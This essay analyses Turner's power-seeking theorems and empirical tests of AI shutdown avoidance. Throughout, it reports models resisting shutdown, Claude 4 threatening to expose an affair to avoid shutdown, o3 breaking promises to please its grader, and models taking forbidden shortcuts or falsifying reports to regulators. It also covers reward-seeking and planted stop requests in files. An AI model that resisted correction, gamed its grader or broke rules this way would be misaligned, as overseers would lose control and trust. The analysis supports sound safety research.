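By March 2024, Turner's tone had changed. In a footnote to *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he jokes that writing the 2021 and 2022 papers made him something of an expert on "irrelevant counting arguments". He also says that he misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems because he thought of reinforcement learning as reward maximization.

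The footnote is attached to a sentence about predicting what training will produce by counting functions, a method that fails for overfitting. "Irrelevant" is therefore most naturally read as meaning that Turner had stopped believing that a count of reward functions, or of anything similar, could establish which systems training is likely to create. He does not report an error in either paper's proofs in any of these statements.

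Turner withdrew his prediction that capable agents would tend to resist shutdown. In the discussion with Ngo, he had inferred this from the fact that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. That inference needs both a link between reward and goals and a reason to think that training spreads goals fairly evenly, and Turner came to reject the arguments he had relied on for each.

The lead author continued to accept the mathematics. At least until he presented the 2022 paper, he also held that if a system chooses plans to bring about some outcome, and its goal could as easily favour one outcome as another, it will more often than not have reason to keep its options open. This is compatible with calling the papers irrelevant to how scheming might arise in training, because one can doubt that training produces such a system and still want to know what it would do.

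The condition applies to the outcomes that an agent represents when it plans, so checking it requires knowing how the agent's model of the world divides up those outcomes. A programmer can read the states of Pac-Man from the program's inputs, but nobody can yet identify these divisions in a large network as confidently. Applying the theorems to the outcomes an agent represents avoids the mistake about reward, but it makes their assumptions much harder to check.

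The 2024 essay is also narrower than its title suggests. Turner disputes that developers will accidentally produce a schemer by scaling up language models with ordinary pretraining and a little reinforcement learning from human feedback. He sets aside systems that people deliberately train to act autonomously. He still worried that people would turn models into agents and assign them large-scale projects, and that competition would pressure people to hand economic decisions to machines.

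A commenter asked about training capable models for a very long time on tasks that reward real outcomes, until they learn to pursue outcomes in general. Turner replied that this could be a very bad idea, since training for agency might well produce agency, although he didn't think disaster was the obvious result. A few months later, in September 2024, he wrote that he no longer felt very pessimistic about the technical problem of alignment, and that most of the risk he still saw came from misuse.

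### Models that follow the grader

The 2024 essay claimed that nobody had ever used reinforcement learning to train an artificial system that intentionally seeks to maximize reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) have since provided direct evidence on this question in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They tested saved copies of OpenAI's o3 model from four stages of a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

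They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers. Measuring this is hard because a model that aims to help users and one that aims for a high score will usually act the same way. Telling the model in a prompt what the grader rewards doesn't solve the problem, because a capable model may recognize the test and give the answer it thinks the testers want.

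Højmark and colleagues instead changed the model's beliefs by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. Both copies then wrote code, and the difference in their code showed whose preference the model followed. The preferences had to conflict because, in early experiments with only one party's preferences, models tended to assume that the other parties wanted the same thing.

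The researchers first checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most cases, except that the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

They then trained 36 copies of each o3 checkpoint, covering three coding-style questions and every pairing of four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law). The preference for the grader over each of the other parties grew between the early and late checkpoints, averaged over 14 coding evaluations. Preferences among the other three changed comparatively little, so it is unlikely that the later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents. The growth was clear on two of the four main evaluations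 and mixed on the other two.

A further experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then faced a task that it could complete only by using the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | Believes grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed |
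|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late checkpoint's 87 per cent was close to its rate before it read any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewards completed tasks barely changed its behaviour. Its behaviour changed far more when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. Perhaps it had already been acting as though graders mainly reward finished tasks. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar pattern.

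In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalls that leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure. It then reasons that its responses are usually graded on whether the tests pass. It makes the promise and breaks it.

These results make Turner's claim a poor description of reinforcement learning now, though they can't show that it was false when he made it, because o3 didn't exist yet. Højmark and colleagues also cite work by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the model's internal representation of graders changed its behaviour and lowered the reward it earned in training. If the model had merely picked up habits that happened to score well, suppressing that representation should have had much less effect.

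In the essay, Turner discusses an agent that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game, which learned to drive in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Turner points out that training had directly reinforced the circling, so the case is no evidence that an AI would decide by itself to pursue reward. The o3 results are harder to explain this way. The model switched to whichever quotation marks an invented memo described as the grader's favourite, though no grader had reinforced it for doing so, and it was thus applying a general tendency to a new belief.

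Turner's account of reward, in which it strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action, is unaffected. If a model sometimes reasons about how it will be graded, and scores higher when it does, training will strengthen that habit. Because the habit helps in many tasks, it may spread further than any skill that helps in only one. So the update rule in Turner's essay can produce a reward-seeker, though it doesn't make one inevitable. Turner was right that the phrase "maximize reward" doesn't establish what goals trained systems have, but he was mistaken if he expected that they would still not seek reward as training progressed.

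The o3 results concern mostly coding tasks and models without safety training, which limits what they establish. The size of the effect can also vary greatly between models. On one matter of coding style, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points, while Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, went only from 2 to 15. The method also doesn't show whether a model values reward for its own sake or seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding changes to its goals. The results don't contradict Turner's argument about pretraining with a little human feedback, because a long run of reinforcement learning on capabilities is much closer to the training the commenter had asked him about.

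Even if some trained models do pursue reward, the 2021 theorems don't apply to them with the training reward as the goal. A model that does whatever it thinks the grader rewards has the same aim under every reward function, and only its beliefs about the grader vary. The late o3 checkpoint is retargetable through these beliefs, in the sense of the 2022 paper, because swapping the two parties' preferences moves it from mostly breaking its promise to mostly keeping it. The early checkpoint mostly keeps the promise either way.

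Any majority that followed from this would be a majority of possible beliefs about graders, and developers strongly influence what a model believes about its grader. A reward-seeker that believes its grader rewards shutting down on request has a reason to shut down for as long as it expects the grader to score it, however many alternatives it could reach. Højmark and colleagues warn that in the extreme case such a model might try to seize control of the reward process. That would be power-seeking, but the model would be doing it because control over the grader serves its particular goal, regardless of how many other goals favour power.

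## What tests on trained systems can show about the theorems

If a model resists shutdown because its particular goal requires it to keep running, that is no evidence about how many other goals would have the same effect. Researchers have nevertheless measured how often trained systems avoid shutdown or take other steps that would help with many goals. Whether these measurements bear on the theorems depends on what pattern we should expect if the number of outcomes an action leaves available matters.

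### A pattern across many agents

Suppose a very patient agent can either shut down or stay on and reach any of *m* other endings. If its goal is equally likely to rank any of these *m* + 1 endings highest, it stays on with probability *m*/(*m* + 1), which is 50 per cent for one other ending and 90 per cent for nine. In a large group of agents with varied goals, avoiding shutdown should therefore become more common as staying on keeps more endings open. If it doesn't, the number of endings isn't affecting whether those agents avoid shutdown.

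The theorems describe a pattern across goals, so testing one agent with one goal cannot detect it. If the agent shuts down, it may belong to the minority whose goals favour shutdown, which the theorems allow. If it stays on, its goal may have favoured that for reasons unrelated to the number of options it keeps open. Running the same agent a thousand times measures only the randomness in its choices, because its goal stays the same.

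Language models are a more complicated case because a user can give the same model a different task in every prompt. If the model adopts each task as its goal, a varied set of prompts works somewhat like a population of agents. But people rarely assign a task that a model can best achieve by shutting down, so the prompts leave out many of the permuted goals that the theorems count. A high rate of shutdown avoidance might therefore reflect only what people ask for.

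### Maps of POWER and an off switch

Edouard Harris, co-founder of Gladstone AI, calculated POWER on small grids by drawing random reward functions and finding the optimal policy for each. On a 3×3 grid, an agent has more POWER in the centre than in a corner. If it cares only about the next reward and rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, POWER is 5/6 in the centre, where it can choose among five squares, and 3/4 in a corner, where it can choose among three. In a maze, short-sighted agents have the most POWER at any junction, and far-sighted agents have the most at a few junctions near the middle of the maze.

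Harris also extended POWER to two agents and found that agents with unrelated goals tended to compete for the same useful positions. He called this "direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis". But he used value iteration, an algorithm that computes optimal policies, so the experiments don't test what a program that learns by trial and error would do. The colours in his animated map can also exaggerate differences, because they run from the lowest to the highest POWER in each frame. At γ = 0.99, the POWER of neighbouring squares can differ by at most 0.01.

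*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), an early set of test environments, includes one where an agent may be interrupted on its way to a goal but can take a longer route that disables the interruption. That route earns the highest reward, so an optimal agent would take it. But Q-learning is indifferent to the interruptions because it can learn about one policy while following another. Two agents with the same reward and the same available outcomes can therefore behave differently at an off switch if they use different learning algorithms, and the number of outcomes doesn't explain the difference.

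### Maths problems and a shutdown warning

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues first published results from a much-discussed experiment on language models in 2025. As Thorstad describes it, they gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

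Schlatter and colleagues then told the models to comply with shutdown requests. Resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. With a clearer instruction, Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time. When they told it that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction", it resisted 2 per cent of the time.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were unsure which instruction took priority. Thorstad reports that when they clarified this and how to comply, resistance disappeared in all three models they tested. It also disappeared when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them. In another version, they asked for shutdown only after a model had finished its problems, and every model complied.

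Thorstad gives four reasons not to draw broad conclusions from the original study: nothing harmful was at stake, there was only one task, clearer instructions could remove the resistance, and the problem lay largely with one model out of thirteen. The last reason applies only to resistance that persisted despite an instruction to comply. Without that instruction, the three most capable models all resisted most of the time.

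At least four explanations could account for the behaviour:

- **Pursuit of a goal.** The model aims to finish the problems and works out that it has to keep running to do so.
- **Instructions read literally.** The user asked for all the problems, so the model treats the warning as an obstacle, or even as part of the puzzle.
- **Direct reinforcement.** Training rewarded completed maths problems so often that the model continues out of habit.
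- **Imitation of text.** The model has read many stories about machines that refuse to let people switch them off.

Imitation fits the follow-up results least well. A machine in a story would be most likely to resist when it learned that a successor was about to replace it, yet the models complied. The first two explanations are harder to separate. A clear instruction about priority can remove resistance even if the model had reasoned that shutdown would prevent it from finishing, because the model may give that instruction more weight than the task. Under either explanation, the reason to stay on comes from one assigned task. A model would have the same reason even if staying on allowed it to do nothing except finish those problems.

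Imitation is a more plausible explanation for the result of another well-known test. Anthropic researchers gave fictional emails to Claude 4, from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Concern for its assigned work could also produce this behaviour, but the emails resembled the opening of a thriller, with a motive, a deadline and a secret.

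### Requests to stop during ordinary work

In October 2026, Biyani and colleagues published a much larger test. They inserted requests to stop into records of software repairs, command-line tasks and real developers' conversations with an AI assistant. Seven models each received six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 records, for a total of 63,000 trials. The models could check whether an authorised operator had sent the request.

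They failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on software repairs, 3.6 per cent on command-line tasks and 1.4 per cent on the developers' conversations. The highest rate for any model was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on command-line tasks, and four of the seven stayed at or below 1.1 per cent on both kinds of benchmark task.

These low rates count against using the formula in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* to forecast what such models will do, since it gives at least 90 per cent avoidance when nine or more recurrent states are available. They don't refute the theorems, because developers may have given the models goals from the minority that favour shutdown. The formula's conditions probably don't hold for these models, which may well have seen similar requests in training, but that is also a problem for anyone who wants to apply the formula to them.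 Clark concedes in *The Veto Variable* that a result yields "an incentive, not a prediction" when it gives a direction without a magnitude.

Biyani and colleagues also had another model label the reasons models gave for continuing. On command-line tasks, models called the request suspicious in 39 per cent of non-compliant responses and put the task first in 22 per cent. On software repairs, they gave no reason in about half. Kimi K3 received a warning that its budget for text was nearly exhausted, with an order to stop, and decided to hurry and finish the repair. This could be pursuit of the task, a misreading of the warning, or a habit from training that rewarded finished repairs. The stated reasons can't show which it was, because a model's explanation need not describe what caused its behaviour.

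Without the signature check, non-compliance on command-line tasks rose from 0 to 23 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and from 12 to 48 per cent for Qwen. Biyani and colleagues then planted unauthorised stop requests in files and query results that the models read while working, so that stopping was the wrong response. Fable 5 stopped in one of 32 cases and Qwen in none, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26. Some apparent shutdown avoidance may therefore be a general reluctance, deliberately encouraged by developers, to obey text from an unknown source.

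Doubt about a request's source can't easily explain why some models continued even after verifying it. In the developers' conversations, 61 per cent of non-compliant responses came after the model had verified the request. Models refused least often when the request said that the team had cancelled the task, which suggests that unfinished work contributes to refusals. But cancelling a task removes one reason to continue while leaving the model able to reach nearly all the outcomes it could reach before.

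### Does usefulness make a difference?

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues came closer to isolating a cause. They gave ten models seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as moving another team's budget or interfering with a scheduled shutdown. Each task had eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times. The models took the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent), and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those cases.

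In two of the versions, the rules permitted the shortcut, and the only difference was whether it would help with the task. The reported rates correspond to the models taking it in 17 of 210 runs when it helped and 1 of 210 when it didn't. This is good evidence that usefulness affects what the models do. But any good assistant might take a permitted shortcut that helps with the task, so this comparison doesn't show that usefulness leads models to break rules.

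Another comparison tested rule-breaking. Models took a forbidden shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the official procedure worked. When the researchers blocked that procedure, so that a model couldn't finish without the shortcut, the number rose to 37. Telling the models that success was critical did not change the rate. According to a review of the records, models had usually tried the official procedure first and had linked the shortcut to the task in their own comments.

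Pursuit of the assigned task explains this pattern well, and so does training that rewarded finished tasks. Imitation of stories about rebellious machines explains it poorly, since a model imitating such stories would probably react more to high stakes than to a blocked form. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that evidence of usefulness within a task does not by itself establish convergence across final goals. To test convergence, they would have had to vary how many goals a shortcut served, but each of their shortcuts served only the task at hand.

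### Rates that rise and fall during training

In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Their benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks on themes such as evading shutdown, self-replication and deception. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson used it to test one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at sixteen stages of training.

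The model first learned to imitate example answers, then to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, and finally to earn rewards from an automatic checker on problems such as maths and code. GPT-4o judged whether each response showed instrumental behaviour. The table gives the rate of such responses at four of the stages.

| Stage of training | Responses judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 25.0% |
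| After learning from preferences | 38.2% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 46.1% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

A larger model in the same family also ended lower than it began, at 22.4 per cent, down from 35.5. The tasks didn't change, so a change in the number of outcomes they describe can't explain the rise and fall. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewards for correct answers to narrow problems may leave little incentive for broad instrumental strategies. The model may also have become less likely to write about such strategies without any change in its goals.

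The trajectory depends heavily on the choice of judge. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same responses and agreed with GPT-4o on an average of 69 per cent of them, but a judge that never marked a response as instrumental would have agreed on 68 per cent. The agreement rates at the first and last stages, 75.0 and 88.2 per cent, are exactly what such a judge would have produced. The average gap between the two judges' scores also equals GPT-4o's average score. So Gemini probably marked very few responses as instrumental at any stage.

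Some of the tasks also include instructions that practically request the behaviour being measured. One task is to ensure the success of a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, with instructions to include steps "that humans may not immediately notice". A model that describes covert steps may be pursuing the conference's success or just answering the question.

### The same output from another cause

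The 88 to 95 per cent in the maths experiment is close to the 90 per cent expected if staying on allowed nine possible endings besides shutdown. This match is not evidence for the theorems, because the figures come from repeated runs of individual models on one task. Different causes can produce the same number, as with Darwin's and Fisher's explanations of the sex ratio.

Researchers at the University of California found that models acted to keep *other* models running. They suggested that the models might be imitating human writing, in which people protect relatives and even strangers (Fortune, 2026). One model's survival might sometimes be useful to another, but it needn't give the other any new options. If imitation can produce behaviour that protects another system, it could also produce some of the behaviour that looks like self-preservation.

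Direct reinforcement can have a similar effect. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, points out that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means. If a designer rewards a robot for keeping its battery charged, it may learn to protect its battery even when that serves no further purpose. An observer might take this for instrumental reasoning, although the designer rewarded the behaviour itself.

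Developers can also use reward to weaken such behaviour. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026) describes agents trained with a reward meant to make them neutral about how long they run, so that they wouldn't give anything up to make a longer run more likely. The experiments covered agents trained from scratch and two small language models. A fine-tuned language model reached nearly the maximum score for neutrality. Whether a trained system avoids shutdown can therefore depend on what its developers rewarded as well as what it could achieve by staying on.

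For similar reasons, *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) treats a model's choice between "keep" and "stop" as a benchmark response that does not demonstrate a self-preservation objective, motive or intention.

### An experiment that could tell the explanations apart

Each explanation implies that a different change should affect how often agents avoid shutdown.

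| Explanation | Change that should affect avoidance |
|---|---|
| Number of outcomes | Adding outcomes whose rewards vary separately |
| Pursuit of one assigned goal | Changing whether that goal still requires the agent to run |
| Instructions read literally | Stating which instruction takes priority |
| Direct reinforcement | Changing how often training rewarded staying on |
| Imitation of text | Renaming the options while keeping their consequences |

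None of the studies above makes the first change. An experimenter could do so with small learning agents in four steps:

1. Build an environment with one fork, where one action leads to shutdown and the other leads to *m* other endings. Put every ending the same distance from the fork and pay its reward once, on arrival, so that a longer run brings no extra reward.
2. Choose *m* + 1 different rewards and train agents on permutations drawn evenly from the orbit. Train several agents on each permutation, because chance affects what an agent learns.
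3. Repeat this with *m* equal to 1, 2, 4 and 9, always with two actions at the fork.
4. Add a control in which all the endings other than shutdown pay the same reward as one another.

Agents that learn perfectly should shut down in 50, 33, 20 and 10 per cent of cases as *m* rises, while agents that effectively toss a coin at the fork should shut down half the time whatever *m* is. In the control, survival leads to many states that all give the same reward, so even perfect learners should shut down half the time. With 400 agents in each condition, the standard errors at *m* = 4 and *m* = 9 would be about 2 and 1.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 20 per cent from 10.

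The experimenter could also check the *n*-fold bound of Turner and Tadepalli directly. With shutdown and four other endings, there are 120 permutations of the rewards. If training is four-fold retargetable from shutdown to the other endings, it can favour shutdown in at most 24 of them. If agents reliably shut down in 40 of the permutations, training is not four-fold retargetable in this environment. An average over all the agents might hide this.

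A test of the theorems has to compare two sets of outcomes, one of which contains a relabelled copy of the other, because of Tarsney's negative result about rankings by power in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. An experimenter who ranked environments by how much power they seemed to offer could get a result in either direction without learning anything about the theorems.

Even a clear success would not show how widely goals vary in ordinary training. The experimenter would have spread the goals evenly by permuting the rewards, which real developers don't do, so the result would show only that the learning algorithm carries that spread through to behaviour. A second experiment could measure the variation without permuted rewards. It would keep the reward function fixed, repeat the training many times with different starting parameters and training examples, and record what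 each agent does at a fork that was not in its training.

An easier version would use an existing language model and assign points to the outcomes in its prompt. A capable model would probably choose according to the points and reproduce the expected percentages. This would mainly show that the model can follow instructions, since the experimenter would again have supplied the goals. The setup would still be convenient for testing imitation, because the experimenter could swap the words "shut down" and "continue" without changing the points or consequences.

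The experimenter should decide beforehand what would count as a negative result. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2021 theorem and attributes the lack of clear cases of intentional power-seeking to systems being "not yet sophisticated enough". That may be right, but if this explanation is always available, no observation can count against the theory. In a small environment, the experimenter can easily test the agents' ability by giving each ending the highest reward in turn and seeing whether they learn to reach it. If they can reach every ending and the number of endings still has no effect on how often they shut down, a lack of ability can't explain the result.

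## Which ways of citing the theorems go too far

Under a heading that ends "Why Capable Systems Develop Self-Preservation Goals", Pierucci and colleagues cite a theorem about optimal policies in certain decision problems. How much argument a claim like this needs beyond the theorem depends on what the author wants the theorem to show. Some authors cite the theorems to show that a machine could have reason to avoid shutdown without human-like drives. Others cite them to show a tendency, or to predict what AI systems will do.

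### What a prediction has to assume

Someone who wants to conclude from the theorems that a certain kind of AI system will probably avoid shutdown needs six premises. These premises are the general requirements for getting a prediction from a minimal model, applied to this case.

| Premise | What the theorems contribute | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem is true. | A proof | Nothing |
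| The real situation has the structure the theorem requires. | A statement of that structure | A description of the situation, including the role of chance |
| The system chooses actions for their outcomes. | Nothing, since the results about outcomes assume it | Evidence about how the system makes decisions |
| Its goals are spread evenly enough over the alternatives. | Nothing, since the theorems count every permutation equally | Evidence about which goals training produces |
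| It is competent enough to see the alternatives and reach them. | Proof that it needn't choose well among them | Tests of its abilities |
| Nothing offsets the tendency. | Nothing | Evidence about its other values, its training and its surroundings |

The proofs show only that the theorem is true. The other premises are about the world, and someone could accept every proof and still reject any of those premises.

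In *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, a talk from March 2022, Carlsmith splits a larger argument in the same way. He gives six premises for the claim that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, estimates the probability of each given the ones before it, and multiplies these to get about 5 per cent. By the time of the talk, he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. The argument from the theorems would have only a 33 per cent probability of succeeding if someone gave 80 per cent to each of the last five premises in the table, given the ones before it.

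Carlsmith warns that splitting an argument into more premises can push such figures down arbitrarily, because people are often unwilling to be confident about any one premise. The 33 per cent is also not the probability that the system avoids shutdown, because it might do so for reasons unrelated to the theorems.

Some citations don't need all six premises. A fair test is whether the citing author supports or openly assumes the premises that the citation's wording requires.

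### Reasons without human-like drives

The most modest use of the theorems is in the introduction to the 2021 paper. Turner and colleagues raise the possibility, citing Yann LeCun, Melanie Mitchell and others, that people fear power-seeking machines only because they imagine machines as human. They reply that the tendencies in their theorems come "not from anthropomorphism, but from certain graphical symmetries", meaning symmetries in how states lead to one another.

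The theorem and an example that satisfies its conditions are enough to refute the claim that an agent needs a survival instinct to have a reason to avoid shutdown. The agent in the candy problem has no fear of death and no wish for control, yet under most reward functions it should avoid the ending that closes off the others.

The theorems don't show that worries about real systems are free of anthropomorphism. A person who assumes that a chatbot has a lasting goal may be treating it too much like a human, and the theorems can't be used to correct that mistake because they assume an agent that already has a goal.

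### Claims about a tendency

When an audience member asked after his talk why anyone should believe in instrumental convergence, Carlsmith gave three reasons. First, one can go through particular forms of power, such as energy or technology, and see that each would help with many objectives. Second, people like money, perhaps because it is useful to any agent that wants to influence the world. Third, he said Turner's formal results show that, for a large class of objectives, "there's a strong reason for a system optimizing those objectives" to reach states with more options. He explained that a system that ranks final states will seek access to more of them.

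This claim describes a tendency, and the theorems support most of it. It concerns systems that optimize an objective, so it openly assumes that they choose competently and by outcomes. Carlsmith lists planning and "strategic awareness", which means understanding the world well enough to notice how power would affect one's objectives, as separate conditions for his larger argument. The claim also leaves room for offsetting factors, because a system can have a reason to do something and still not do it.

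Citing the theorems as proof of a "strong" incentive to seek power goes too far. They count the reward functions under which an option is best, but don't measure how much better it is. An agent might gain so little from avoiding shutdown that a small penalty for doing so would make it accept shutdown.

The theorems also don't prove Carlsmith's version of the instrumental convergence hypothesis. It holds that if a system misbehaves because of its objectives, this strongly suggests that it will seek power in the same circumstances. The theorems count all permutations of a reward function, so they can't establish what share of the misaligned ones favour power. Thorstad gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. Its goal is misaligned, but it might only recommend tea too often.

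A reader of the transcript objected to the reference to Turner's work. The reader thought very few people understood which environments the theorems cover, because understanding this requires working through about 20 definitions that build on one another. According to this reader, the theorems generally don't apply when chance affects what happens or when an agent can undo its action, and may not apply when the agent can move in cycles.

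Parts of this objection are too strong, since the theorems allow for chance and the main example in the 2021 paper contains two cycles. But chance usually destroys the exact match that the theorems require, so the objection holds against citing them as proof about a realistic environment. It is weaker against Carlsmith's informal explanation, because in the noisy version of the candy problem the agent waits almost as often as before, even though the theorem fails.

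*The Veto Variable*, published in August 2026, cites the theorems with unusual care. Clark describes the 2022 results as "generic tendencies across goal-space, not facts about any fixed agent". After listing the settings in which researchers have proved or measured power-seeking, Clark adds "We claim no more than that". Clark calls it "an open empirical question" whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as a cost, and mentions Turner's argument that trained policies don't necessarily pursue reward.

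Even this list is slightly too generous, because it counts Harris's grid calculations as measurements in reinforcement learning, although no agent in them learned by trial and error. This makes little difference to Clark's argument, in which the theorems are only supporting evidence that the incentives are typical.

### Claims about what systems will do

In the discussion section of their 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues imagine designers trying to deactivate a misbehaving agent. They write that average-optimal agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". By specifying average-optimal agents, they assume that the agents choose by outcomes and do so competently. But "generally" sounds like a claim about how often this would happen, which depends on how common each reward function is.

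The sentence also equates avoiding a terminal state with stopping people. Pac-Man avoids death by not walking into a ghost. Designers who want to switch off a machine may change their plans in response to what it does, but the model can include them only as part of its fixed rules for how one state leads to the next. To show that an agent would stop them, a model would have to include what they can do, what the agent can do in return, and what the agent would lose by each course of action.

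Turner and colleagues caution that they don't yet formally understand when POWER-seeking disempowers other agents, and that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. The whole discussion therefore gives a fair impression, but the sentence about deactivation is too strong when quoted alone.

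The 2022 paper contains a careful and a careless version of the same prediction. In the careful version, a passage about internal goals that they label as speculation, Turner and Tadepalli write that if the speculation holds, their theory predicts that advanced reinforcement learning will produce power-seeking policies "for most settings of the reward function". The careless version is in their conclusion, where they write that the theory suggests that once training is advanced enough, "the trained agents will tend to seek power over the world".

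The conclusion omits both the speculation and the reference to most settings of the reward function. Developers don't choose reward functions at random, so a claim about most settings could be true even if every system anyone trains accepts shutdown. The words "over the world" overstate the result even more, since the paper's worked examples are about staying alive in Pac-Man and leaving a room in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

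*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives much more argument for its prediction that policies with "broadly-scoped" misaligned goals, which apply over long periods, at large scales or in unfamiliar situations, "will tend to carry out" power-seeking behaviour. Its lead author, Richard Ngo, is also the person who told Turner that optimal policies were the wrong thing to study.

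According to one summary of the theorems, the policies that are best for randomly drawn rewards "statistically tend to move to high-power states" across many environments. This is true when the agent must choose between two branches and one leads to more options, but not when gaining POWER means taking extra steps on the way to a goal the agent could reach directly.

They also write that the results "extend to" agents that learn internally represented goals, citing Krakovna and Kramar. Krakovna and Kramar's result assumes that the agent has learned a goal and that the possible goals are equally likely, so it can't be evidence that training produces such goals or makes them equally likely.

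Most of the support for the prediction comes from outside the theorems. Ngo and colleagues argue that networks will increasingly learn to plan towards goals because planning uses limited data efficiently, and they cite networks that learned to plan routes through unfamiliar places. They expect training to favour goals that have consistently correlated with reward. This is a more realistic account of where goals come from than an even draw over permutations, and under it the prediction depends very little on the count of reward functions.

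It also gives a different reason to expect power-seeking. Many real tasks require resources, so training may repeatedly reinforce getting them until the system wants resources for their own sake. Ngo and colleagues also consider offsetting factors, such as that a system might learn to value honesty along with money. But if its idea of honesty differs even slightly from ours, a search through enough money-making strategies will probably turn up some that only the system considers honest. Their prediction may well be right, but the theorems add little support for it.

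Pierucci and colleagues state the theorem accurately in one sentence, taken almost word for word from the 2021 abstract. In the surrounding text, they write cautiously that capable systems "might develop" instrumental objectives. But their heading leaves out "might" and so presents as fact something the theorem can't establish.

They do offer evidence that trained systems can pursue unintended goals, including the CoinRun agent that ran to the end of the level. But this evidence counts against an even spread of goals, since the agent's apparent goal had worked throughout training. They also suggest that clear cases of intentional power-seeking are missing because systems aren't yet sophisticated enough, which treats competence as the only premise still in doubt. The cases could equally be missing because few trained systems have goals that favour seeking power, or because something offsets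 the tendency.

### Avoiding shutdown and disempowering humanity

Even a successful prediction about shutdown would not complete the usual argument for catastrophe. Thorstad distinguishes Goal Pursuit, the claim that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue values such as power, from Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that they would be likely to pursue these values so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Most people seek some power, but hardly anyone seeks total control over humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find the prospect unappealing, not just because they would fail.

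Thorstad calls the mistake "premise shifting". In the usual argument, shutdown avoidance answers the objection that people could switch off any system that tried to disempower them. That answer matters only if there is already reason to think a system would try. The formal definition of POWER doesn't provide one, because an agent can seek a better position from which to save whales or benefit humanity. Turner and Tadepalli themselves mention a robotic cartographer that we would *want* to prevent its own deactivation.

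One reply is that a system might have to disempower people to stay on. Ngo and colleagues argue that people would use whatever power they had to disable or correct a misaligned system, which would give it a reason to take that power away. It is also hard for one side to gain some kinds of power, such as military power, without the other side losing some. These arguments are reasonable, but they apply only if people and the system are already in conflict and the system has no easier way to stay on.

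A system may often have an easier way to avoid shutdown than removing the people who can switch it off. Clark's *The Veto Variable* lists four responses to people who can override a system: complying with them, becoming indispensable to them, influencing them, and removing them. Clark leaves open which one an agent would choose, because that depends on what it would have to give up for each. A system that avoids shutdown by becoming indispensable may still leave people able to switch it off if they change their minds.

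Concern for people might also restrain a system less than Thorstad hopes. Suppose it aims to maximize the total welfare of eight billion people, a thousand of whom have the authority to override it. If nobody else is worse off, manipulating those thousand harms only one person in eight million, so concern for total welfare gives the system little reason not to do it. Clark notes that this reasoning fails on theories of welfare that count living under an unaccountable power as a loss for everyone. The disagreement is about what the system values, which a theorem that treats all permutations alike can't settle.

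Carlsmith avoids premise shifting by making disempowerment a separate premise. In 2021, he estimated a 65 per cent chance, given the earlier premises, that misaligned systems would cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. If that happened, he estimated only a 40 per cent chance that such failures would grow until they disempowered all of humanity.

### The best case for predicting anyway

Anyone who wants to use the theorems for prediction can point out that developers are trying to bring trained policies closer to optimality. Turner and Tadepalli argued in 2022 that training agents was safe at the time only because those agents couldn't learn the complex series of actions needed to stay on against their designers' wishes. Carlsmith expects strong incentives to build systems that make plans and understand the world, since such systems could run companies or help design policy. A system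 like that would probably notice if staying on would help it achieve its goal, even if nobody had trained it to avoid shutdown.

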